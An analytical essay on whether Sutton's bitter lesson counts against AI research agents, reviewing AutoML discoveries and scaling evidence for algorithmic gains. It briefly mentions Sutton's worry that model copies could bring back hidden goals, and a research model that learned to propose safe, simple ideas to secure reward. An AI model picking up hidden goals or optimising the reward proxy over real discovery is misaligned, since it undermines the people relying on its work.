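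Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, makes the related point that imitation saves a great deal of computation. He concedes that babies and animals may not learn by imitation, but says that discarding what people and evolution have already learned would mean repeating the computation that produced it. Karpathy, in a post reprinted by MarketNews, called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting reinforcement learning from scratch. But by Patel's later estimate, leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times the roughly 200 million that a person hears and reads before adulthood.

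Sutton answered that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

Patel and Sutton could each cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as evidence. It began by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself, and it beat the best human players, as Patel's argument would suggest. Its successors dropped the human games and became stronger, as Sutton's argument would suggest. Similarly, a research agent built on a language model could take over much of AI research before a system that learns from experience replaces it. Sutton's forecast therefore casts more doubt on the role of language models in automating research than on whether research will be automated.

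### Automated researchers and the next 70 years

Later in the interview, Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems do the research. He read the essay as saying that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton accepted this reading. Patel said that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do research, the number of researchers would grow as fast as computation, because they would run on it. He suggested that it might then make sense to have millions of them craft elaborate, specialized solutions.

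Suppose that computation grows fourfold a year while the number of human researchers stays the same. After five years, there is about a thousand times as much computation per researcher, and methods that need a person's attention have fallen far behind. But if the researchers are programs that use a fixed share of the computation, computation per researcher stays the same, which removes one of the main reasons that methods needing a researcher's attention fall behind.

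Sutton resisted the premise, saying that if AGI already exists, "we're done", and that researchers who are not superhuman could impart only knowledge that is not superhuman. Patel replied that AlphaGo was superhuman and AlphaZero was even better. Sutton pointed out that AlphaZero had improved by giving up human knowledge, so he saw no reason to bring in expertise from other agents. When Patel pressed him, he dismissed the question of whether the lesson would hold: "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" He called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

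His AlphaZero example still has some force. The 2019 essay gave three reasons why human knowledge and computation conflict in practice, and at least one would still apply if machines did the research, because they too could complicate a method until it made poor use of extra computation. The limit on researchers' time would become a question of how to divide computation between research and training. Psychological commitment might persist if copies of one model shared a bias towards the same approach, or it might weaken if they were easier to talk out of it than human researchers. But Sutton's concession matters more, because it means that neither side can cite the bitter lesson as a law about a period in which machines do the research.

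Sutton was more interested in what an AI should do with extra computing power. It could make itself more capable, or it could send out copies to learn about other things and report back. He did not know which was better, and he worried that what the copies learned could contain viruses or hidden goals and corrupt the original. Laboratories face a similar choice whenever they give their research agents more computing power.

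### Sutton's 2026 statements

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab is trying to build agents that keep learning while they operate. Sutton held his views on language models before he had a company that stood to benefit from those views, but he made his later statements as a competitor of language-model developers.

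Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, explained their position on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said he had recently tried to state the bitter lesson in 26 words. As he recalled it, he wrote that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them and should focus on learning methods that scale with computation. He added that AI still needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale. Asked about language models, he called them a positive example because they made enormous scaling possible, and also a negative one because the finite supply of human text eventually holds them back. He had taken a similar position in a lecture at MIT in May where, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said "We just have to see" about the chance that another approach will supersede language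 models.

The remark about algorithms weakens the argument that the bitter lesson counts against automating AI research. Pandey invoked the lesson to argue that AI will not improve itself endlessly through better algorithms, but Sutton thinks the field lacks better algorithms, and he has founded a company, Oak Lab, to find them. It aims to build a model with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Sutton estimates that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the model would have to run on 2,000 watts on today's hardware. Javed thinks the right algorithms could already use less than that. Sutton and Javed may be wrong, but Sutton's views don't support the claim that algorithms matter little.

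Oak Lab's approach is also far from proven. At MIT, Sutton acknowledged that he had no large-scale examples of his proposed design, OaK, because it needs networks that can reliably learn new things without losing old ones. In a speech that July, reported in Chinese in 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said that AGI might take another five, ten or even 20 years. Even by his estimate, language models could have a long time to change how people do AI research.

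On the podcast, Sutton also rejected synthetic data, which laboratories generate to make up for the shortage of human text. Javed objected that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. He asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation. This is a fair criticism of a process that depends on human experts, but research agents would remove much of that dependence if they generated data, trained models on them and kept whatever helped.

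Sutton also objects on the basis of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so synthetic data will always be wrong somewhere and an agent must keep learning about the part of the world it meets. This objection applies less to AI research than to robotics. Unlike a simulated drone, which only roughly copies a real one, a small training run is a real experiment, even if it is a poor guide to a larger run.

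### Whose knowledge the models contain

Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and she doubts that many researchers in her field believe it. The "soft" reading is that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation. She argues that language models may not support even the soft reading, depending on whose knowledge counts.

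Sutton's 2019 essay was about researchers who use "their human knowledge of the domain", and it did not mention knowledge in text written by millions of other people. Rogers calls this a loophole, since a team can build no linguistic theory into its model and still train it on everything that linguists have published. On a literal reading of the essay, such a model would be a success for general methods. Rogers thinks this reading misses how much the model depends on people.

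Rogers blames the comparison with games. A chess program can generate any number of games, select which positions to practise, and get information of uniform quality. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her slides on the same argument, Rogers accepts that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but says the facts and linguistic patterns must keep coming from people.

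Engineers also put knowledge into language models deliberately. They try different mixtures of training text and keep those that raise scores on chosen benchmarks. Rogers compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that engineers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Choosing data this way seems closer to what Sutton criticized than training on the internet does, because engineers are using their own ideas about what the model needs to know.

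Sutton objected to building human knowledge into AI systems because the gains plateau and the knowledge gets in the way of using more computation. Whether human text counts as built-in knowledge in this sense depends on whether it has the same effects. For years it did the opposite, because it gave models the data to make use of more computation. It becomes an obstacle if the text runs out, or if models cannot get beyond what its writers knew.

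Language models can go beyond human text, at least where a program can check the result. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve the best known bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, an open problem in mathematics. The best human bound was 0.380927 and theirs was 0.380876, where lower is better. The improvement is tiny, but the new bound was not in any human text.

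Rogers's view is compatible with this. She says a system can't avoid depending on people when human knowledge, and not only physics or abstract logic, is a large part of what it models. AI research includes both kinds of problem. How fast a program runs on a chip is a fact about the chip, but the score in *autoresearch* measures how well a small model predicts human writing. An agent can experiment to find which network predicts that writing best, but people still have to supply it.

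### Learning from experiments

A research agent already has much of what Sutton finds missing in a language model. It has a goal, such as lowering the loss. It acts by changing the code, and it gets a result that no person told it in advance. But it usually doesn't learn in his sense, because its weights stay fixed while it works. It keeps its results in notes or in its context, the text the model reads before it responds.

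On the podcast, Sutton ridiculed the idea of getting PhD-level expertise from a system whose "weights never change". Javed accepted that new context changes how a model behaves, and that the coding company Cursor updates some model weights using data from its users. He considers this inefficient because it pools thousands of people's data into one update. A laboratory could do something similar with research agents by training each new model on records of what the previous one tried. The weights would then change between versions, but not during a project.

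Laboratories can also train a model on the results of research, which answers more of Sutton's objection. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried this with a model that proposed ideas for training other language models. A separate system turned each idea into code and ran it, and the resulting performance became the reward. In one task, the ideas had to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics. Over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average accuracy that the ideas achieved rose from 25% to 34%.

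The best idea in each round, however, showed no clear improvement. In a second task, on pretraining, the model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. Ideas that failed to run received no reward, and longer reasoning tended to produce ideas that failed, so the model learned to reason less and propose simple ideas that were likely to run. An evolutionary search that used stronger models and kept their weights fixed did find much better methods than the starting point.

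The training objective may explain part of this failure. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but a researcher would accept 99 failures for one breakthrough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained their model to maximize log E[exp(βR)] instead, where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much the best attempts count. Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 10% of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe idea has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. But with β set to 10, the safe idea scores 5 and the risky one about 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

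Their system, TTT-Discover, applies this objective while the model works on a single problem. It makes 512 attempts, updates the weights, and repeats the process 50 times, often starting from its most promising earlier solutions. A run costs around $500. Besides the Erdős bound, it produced code for one graphics-processor task that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Faster code of this kind is useful in AI research. Yuksekgonul and colleagues defend the approach with an argument close to Sutton's, that learning has often superseded search on hard problems such as Go and protein folding.

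Updating weights during a task has since become an active research area. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, counted 87 papers and concluded that the division between training and use is disappearing.

 

Such updates can also backfire, because an agent that trains on its own actions produces some of its own training data. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) warns that when the agent gets stuck, further updates can reinforce behaviour that has already failed.

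The best direct test of Sutton's complaint about fixed weights suggests that they are less of a limitation than he thinks, at least over short periods. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the weight updates in TTT-Discover and a similar system with a written memory. One part of the memory holds practical lessons about what makes programs fail, and the other holds ideas that have raised scores, which the model adapts to new attempts. The version with memory beat the published results for weight updates on all five mathematical tasks and used 83–85% less computation. On the Erdős problem it reached 0.380862.

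The margins were small, and in two of the nine comparisons even plain search, with neither memory nor weight updates, slightly beat the published results for weight updates. The tasks were also mathematical constructions, which Sutton already treats as a special case. He could add that people designed the memory, and that hand-designed components usually help in the short term. He is concerned with how new concepts form over a long working life, and searches of only 50 to 65 steps can't test that.

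People also remain involved in training agents for research. Rogers cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis also expects that developing autonomous researchers will require a lot of data and task curation. If people must choose every task and write every scoring rule, the agents get human knowledge through those tasks and rules instead of through pretraining text.

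Slow feedback is harder to overcome. Patel, in *The next paradigm*, notes that reinforcement learning struggles where results take months and nobody can rerun the same situation thousands of times to see which action worked. Small machine-learning experiments are fast and repeatable enough to be nearly ideal for it, but the largest training runs are not. To choose well among ideas for a large run, an agent has to predict from smaller runs how each idea would turn out. Sutton said on the podcast that the field has no systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to predict what it needed for planning in board games and Atari games, looks like a counterexample, and Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself. Sutton's objection is therefore weakest for experiments that take minutes and strongest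 for judgements about the most expensive runs.

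## What became of AutoML's discoveries as computing power grew

AutoML programs had to predict the results of large training runs from small ones long before research agents did. The first premise in the case against is that larger models soon made AutoML's discoveries unimportant, and the best test of it is what happened to the programs' choices. Most of the complete networks they designed have fallen out of use, but some smaller components have lasted. Most of the changes that people designed in the same years failed too.

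### Image networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each, and it could also link the layer to earlier ones. They trained every network the controller described and rewarded the controller for high validation accuracy. The best of 12,800 networks misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10. This was 0.09 percentage points better than the best earlier network of a similar design, but their results also include a human-designed network, a version of DenseNet, with an error of 3.46%.

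The search used 800 graphics processors at once. White and colleagues, in their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, say it took two weeks, while another survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days. The total was therefore between about 11,000 and 22,000 processor-days. Searches soon needed far less computing. ENAS, a later method that lets candidate networks share weights instead of training each one from scratch, took about ten hours on one processor.

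Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text one word at a time. On a standard language-modelling test, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, beating the previous best by 3.6. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) The cell soon became obsolete because researchers developed alternatives to recurrent networks, including the Transformer, that were faster and easier to train. Size had little to do with it. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) noted that earlier searches for language networks had all looked for better recurrent networks. Zoph and Le's search could not have found a Transformer because its options did not include the necessary parts.

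*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of 100 networks. At each step, it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed one connection or operation in the copy, trained it, added it to the population and discarded the oldest network. Training 20,000 small networks took 450 graphics processors about a week. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to beat human designs. It reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet at a size similar to its rivals'. The team then enlarged it until they ran out of memory, which raised its accuracy to a record 83.9%, so scale contributed to one of AutoML's best-known successes.

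People had also decided most of AmoebaNet's design. It stacked repeated cells in a fixed arrangement. Each cell combined five pairs of operations chosen from a list of eight, and the team set the number of cells and filters by hand.

Google's EfficientNet, from 2019, combined search with scaling more deliberately. A search chose a small starting network, and a hand-designed rule then increased its depth, width and image resolution together. Vision Transformers, which appeared the following year, cut an image into patches and treat them much as a language model treats words, so they have little built-in knowledge of images. Once researchers pretrained them on large enough collections of images, they overtook convolutional networks like EfficientNet on the standard benchmarks. Of all these cases, this one fits Sutton's account best, because a more general design won when data and computation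 became plentiful. But EfficientNet's designers had limited the search to convolutional networks, so it could not have found a Vision Transformer.

### The Evolved Transformer

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le looked for a better Transformer in a space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs. In trial searches on English–German translation, starting from random designs led to networks with a perplexity of 5.23, worse than the ordinary Transformer's 4.75. Searches that started from copies of the Transformer reached 4.50. The researchers looked for a task that needed less computation and would still predict results on the full one, but found none. They therefore trained candidates on the translation task itself and abandoned the weak ones early. In the main search, they dropped more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates at the first check.

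*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of such a search at up to $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for one run of a newer method that did slightly better in three of four cases.

The Evolved Transformer's advantage over the ordinary Transformer shrank as the models grew. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, the gain was 0.7 points at 7 million parameters, 0.5 at about 60 million and 0.2 at about 210 million. Perplexity was 12% lower than the ordinary Transformer's at the smallest size but less than 3% lower at the largest. David So and colleagues suspected that the big models were overfitting, and they recovered some of the gain by making the network deeper instead of wider. A deep version set a record of 29.8 BLEU. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation*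 (2021) reported 29.7 from a model of about the same size that trained in only three days on eight graphics processors.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested whether such improvements carried over to other settings. They rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes in one codebase and trained each network to fill in missing text. The plain Transformer, with 223 million parameters, finished with a loss of 1.838, better than the Evolved Transformer's 1.863. The Evolved Transformer also completed 12% fewer training steps per second, although each step used fewer arithmetic operations. In later tests, it did better than the plain Transformer at language understanding and question answering, much worse at summarizing, and about the same at English–German translation, the task it had been evolved for.

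The test may have been somewhat unfair, because Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, including a learning rate that fell with the inverse square root of the number of steps. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le had found that such a schedule suited the plain Transformer but that their own design trained best with a cosine schedule. Narang and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that a really useful change should not depend on careful tuning.

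The Evolved Transformer did not become the standard design. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual components of today's open language models, and the Evolved Transformer's wide convolutions are not among them. Two of its other components, Swish and gated linear units, are now standard, but a person chose the way they are combined.

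### Swish and SwiGLU

An activation function is the simple non-linear step between a network's matrix multiplications. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built alternatives from basic operations such as squares, sines and products. They tested each one by training a 20-layer image network for 10,000 steps. They tried every function in the smaller search spaces and used a controller like Zoph and Le's for the larger ones, which held up to about a trillion possibilities. The best function was Swish:

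Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here β is either a constant or a number that the network learns. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. For comparison, a year of tuning and enlarging one family of image networks had gained 1.3 points.

Swish looks like AutoML's clearest success because many large language models now use it as part of SwiGLU, a component of the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention in a Transformer. Zhao and colleagues count SwiGLU as part of the standard design of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) confirms that the Qwen3 report specifies it.

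Most of the credit, however, belongs to people. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies the activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated layer also multiplies x by another matrix, V, and uses the result to scale the activated numbers one by one, giving Swish(xW) ⊗ xV in the case of SwiGLU. Human researchers invented the gating. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several activation functions with and without it, keeping the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same:

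| Feed-forward layer | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU, a human-designed function | 1.633 |

Language models would probably be much the same today if the search for activation functions had never happened. Swish alone was no better than ReLU. Gating with no activation function produced about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement, and a human-designed function worked as well as Swish inside the gate. Shazeer also set Swish's parameter β to 1, and Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already proposed this version for reinforcement learning.

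Shazeer's method was itself a small search by hand. He tested a list of variants, kept the best and offered no explanation for their success beyond "divine benevolence".

### Squared ReLU

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave its search much more freedom. Instead of choosing among ready-made layers, the search assembled the repeating block of a language model from basic operations such as addition, maximum and matrix multiplication. Self-attention was not one of these operations, but the search could build it from them. The number of possible programs was enormous, and most were useless. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search again started from copies of the Transformer, evaluated about 25,000 programs and used roughly 27,500 hours on TPU v2 chips, an early generation of Google's AI processors.

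Two changes account for most of Primer's benefit. One squares the output of ReLU, and the other adds a short convolution to attention, which mixes each position's values with those just before it. At 537 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of T5, a Google language model from 2019, with 4.2 times less computation.

By then T5 was a weak baseline, and So, Mańke and colleagues also tested a version with several human-designed improvements, including SwiGLU. The original T5 needed 15,700 chip-hours to reach its final quality. The improved version reached that quality in 4,600 and Primer in 3,800, so people had already found most of the saving. When the improved T5 trained for longer, Primer matched its final quality with half the computation. But the team warns that at a fixed model size such ratios grow with training time, so a researcher could inflate them by training the baseline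 for longer than necessary. Primer also had no advantage over the improved Transformer in models with a separate encoder and decoder.

At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third of the computation of a Transformer without the newer human-designed changes. Training that Transformer took about 72,000 chip-hours, on much newer chips than the search used. Using Primer for one run of that size would still have saved more chip-hours than the whole search took.

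The program also chose unusually wide feed-forward layers. These helped a great deal at about 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so the team left them out of the final design.

Squared ReLU remains competitive, although it is not part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues describe. When they replaced SwiGLU with it in 2026, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose by 0.5 percentage points in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and by 0.9 in one with 3 billion. The evidence is weak, because the smaller model's gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of changes tested, and the larger model was trained only once with each version.

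### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched for a better optimizer among programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They started from AdamW, a widely used human-designed optimizer, and used an evolutionary search to add, delete or alter one statement at a time. A random search of two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW. The evolutionary search took about 3,000 days of TPU v2 time, and each trial ran for less than 20 minutes on one chip. The team then simplified the winning program by removing steps such as taking the arcsine of the gradient.

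The result, Lion, is only a few lines long. Let w be the weights, g the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), m a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the strength of a pull towards zero. Each update has three steps:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Apart from weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, Lion changes every weight by the same amount at each step. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

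Lion's largest reported savings in computation were fivefold for pretraining image classifiers, 2.3-fold for image generators and twofold for language models. However, Lion was not significantly better than AdamW on some large collections of text and captioned images. It also raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large model, BASIC-L, from 90.9% to 91.1% after fine-tuning, and by 2.6 points when the model had no ImageNet training. AmoebaNet's record five years earlier was 83.9%, so Lion contributed 0.2 of the 7.2 points between that record and BASIC-L's fine-tuned result. The rest came from other changes, including larger models and more data. On this benchmark, the doubters are right about the relative importance of AutoML's discoveries.

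By 2023 Google was using Lion to train a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But Lion did not replace AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues used for all their runs in 2026. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, still treats it as an open question whether an optimizer that a program discovers on small tasks will work in full-scale language-model training.

### AutoML-Zero and a learned reinforcement-learning rule

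Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) went furthest in trying to remove human choices from the search. It started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, and rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard way of training them. Chen and colleagues point out that the project tried to search every part of a machine-learning system but evaluated the results on toy tasks. They cite it as an inspiration for their own search, which produced a useful optimizer after they narrowed the problem and supplied AdamW as a starting point.

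In the later searches too, programs given a wider space to search depended more on a good human design to start from. Sutton would presumably object to that starting point as built-in knowledge, but without it the programs found nothing useful with the computation available to their designers.

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule that beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The rule is a neural network that determines how an agent updates its behaviour and predictions, and the program adjusted it using the experience of many agents in many environments. Chen and colleagues had complained that earlier learned optimizers, developed on a few small tasks, did not generalize well to large ones. DeepMind's result suggests that broader experience can help, because the rule improved as the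 team added computation and more varied environments, and it also worked in environments that were not used to discover it.

Of these cases, this one best supports the argument for automation, because the discovery process itself benefited from scale. The rule is too recent for anyone to know whether it will last. It was also tested in games and similar simulations, where experience is much easier to gather than in large language model training.

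### Human-designed changes from the same years

AutoML's record counts against machine researchers in particular only if people's ideas did better, and results from Narang and colleagues suggest that typical human ideas did not. The team tested 17 alternative architectures, of which people had designed 16 and AutoML had found one, the Evolved Transformer. It had the eighth-lowest loss. Of the seven that beat it, four were versions of a single design and the other three had far more parameters.

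Most of the human-designed changes Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference or made the model worse. The useful ones were mostly small, such as SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalizing the numbers inside the network. Several other useful changes had originated in the codebase the team used for the tests. Shazeer was one of the researchers, so the team included an expert at implementing his proposals.

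Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 changes, almost all designed by humans and most newer. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two gave a statistically significant improvement after correction, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion. Squared ReLU, which a program found, ranked fifth.

These comparisons have an important selection bias. Researchers may publish only one of the 20,000 candidates a search tests, and people still discuss only the famous discoveries among those published. People who develop ideas by hand also discard some before publishing, but nobody knows how many. The evidence supports the modest claim that a published AutoML discovery was about as likely to prove useful as a published human idea.

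People made the largest improvements. They invented the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and gated layers, and nothing from AutoML has influenced language models as much. In Narang and colleagues' tests, the Switch Transformer, a human-designed mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest loss. Far more people than search programs were looking for improvements, so it is not surprising that people found more of them. It is harder to explain in this way why people's improvements were also larger, because each search examined tens of thousands of candidates and still produced only modest changes. AutoML's record therefore gives some reason to expect automated research to produce many small improvements, and much less reason to expect it to produce an advance as important as the Transformer.

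### Scale, cost or a narrow search

The evidence only partly supports the claim that larger models made AutoML's designs irrelevant. The Evolved Transformer's gains did shrink as models grew, as did the benefit of Primer's wide layers. But Primer's overall saving in training compute stayed roughly constant from 23 million to 385 million parameters when each model was the best size for its training budget. And Zoph and Le's recurrent cell lost to a different human design, not to a larger version of an ordinary recurrent network.

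The amount of compute that trials require is not a sufficient explanation either. The compute needed for architecture search fell by a factor of hundreds or more within a few years, but the lighter searches did not produce designs that displaced the Transformer. Even a search that used a lot of compute could be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues wanted Lion for training jobs, the larger of which took days on 512 TPU v4 chips. A three-day job would use about 1,500 chip-days, and the search that found Lion ran on much slower chips, so the whole search took no more compute than a few such jobs.

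The computing power needed to test candidates did matter indirectly, because it forced researchers to judge them on small tasks. Lion could end up being used on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than those in its search. Chen and colleagues found that programs often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. In one run, this divergence began only 15% of the way through. To find programs that would generalize, they had to add a separate stage that tested candidates on increasingly large tasks. A research agent that picks winners from five-minute experiments faces the same problem, and faster experiments alone won't solve it.

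The limits on what the programs searched explain most of the decline. The image searches rearranged convolutions while other researchers brought the Transformer to vision, and the search for recurrent cells improved a kind of network that soon became less popular. The discoveries that lasted were small parts that engineers could add to new designs, whereas a complete network could be replaced whenever a person or program designed a better one.

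Supporters of research agents can take some hope from this explanation, because agents can draw on ideas from outside a fixed menu. But the later AutoML searches were already largely free of such a menu. Primer's search could have assembled a block very different from the Transformer's, and Lion's could have produced an optimizer unlike any in use. Both searches changed a good human design in small steps and ended up close to where they started. The freedom to write almost any program, which Karpathy cites as an advantage of agents, was therefore not enough for either search to produce a radically new design.

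## Scaling experiments: whether algorithmic gains shrink or grow with compute

The Evolved Transformer lost most of its advantage as models grew, while Primer's saving in training compute stayed roughly constant. If most algorithmic improvements behave like the Evolved Transformer, the small discoveries of research agents will become worthless in larger models, but if Primer is more typical, they will still be useful, though small compared with the growth in compute. Since 2025, several groups have tested how algorithmic gains change with scale by training competing designs at a range of sizes.

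### Gains that vanish, hold or grow

Researchers usually report a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of training compute, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's gain at C. A method with f(10²⁰) = 2 needs half the compute to match an old-method run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but f(10²⁴) could be 1, 2 or 50.

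As scale increases, the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed for a given result can fall, stay constant or rise. If it falls to 1, the method no longer helps at that scale, and below 1 it does harm. If it stays constant, the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it rises, the method is most useful to the laboratories with the most compute.

Scaling laws help to explain the difference. A model's loss has a floor E, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the part above the floor falls as a power of compute:

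L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

If two methods share the exponent α and differ only in A, then f is constant. If the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one a larger exponent α₂, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

for some constant k, and the gain keeps growing for as long as the power laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a constant 1.3-fold gain equals ln 1.3 / ln 4.1 = 0.186 years of growth, or about 2.2 months. In five years compute grows about 1,160-fold, and the gain then accounts for less than 4% of the combined improvement on a logarithmic scale. It still cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $770 million, and it saves four times as much on a run four times as large, whereas a gain that had fallen to 1 would save nothing. If f instead rose as C^0.28, the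 1.3-fold gain would grow to more than ninefold over those five years.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The exponent 0.28 comes from the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the replacement of LSTMs by Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, the usual choice for language before the Transformer. The team trained LSTMs and two versions of the Transformer on web text. The "Modern Transformer" has features that are now standard, including SwiGLU, while the "Retro Transformer" undoes four changes made after 2017. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and each model family had its own rule for setting the learning rate.

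The team measured individual changes by altering one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
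| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

SwiGLU's gain, which owes little to AutoML, is worth less than six weeks of growth in compute.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the step from LSTM to Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement at this scale, but the Modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For the four changes that separate the Modern and Retro Transformers, multiplication gives a predicted 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends. Gundlach and colleagues compare estimating each gain separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the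 engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. A loop such as *autoresearch* avoids this mistake because it tests each edit on top of those it has already kept, but anyone who adds up the findings of separate agents still makes it.

In the scaling runs, by contrast, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At 2.5 above the floor, which took the LSTM roughly 100 times more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, so the efficiency gain f grows as about C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to the Modern one that the team treats the later changes as scale-invariant. Taken literally, even that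 small difference would multiply the gain by about 1.6 over another 100,000-fold growth in compute, although imperfect tuning could easily account for it.

The second scale-dependent change is in how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws implied that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, the study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that parameters and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the penalty for following the earlier rule, rather than training models to measure it. They found that the penalty first shrinks as compute grows, then increases.

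Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the experiments. The rule fitted small runs well but became increasingly wasteful as laboratories applied it to larger ones. Research agents that extrapolate from small runs could make the same kind of mistake.

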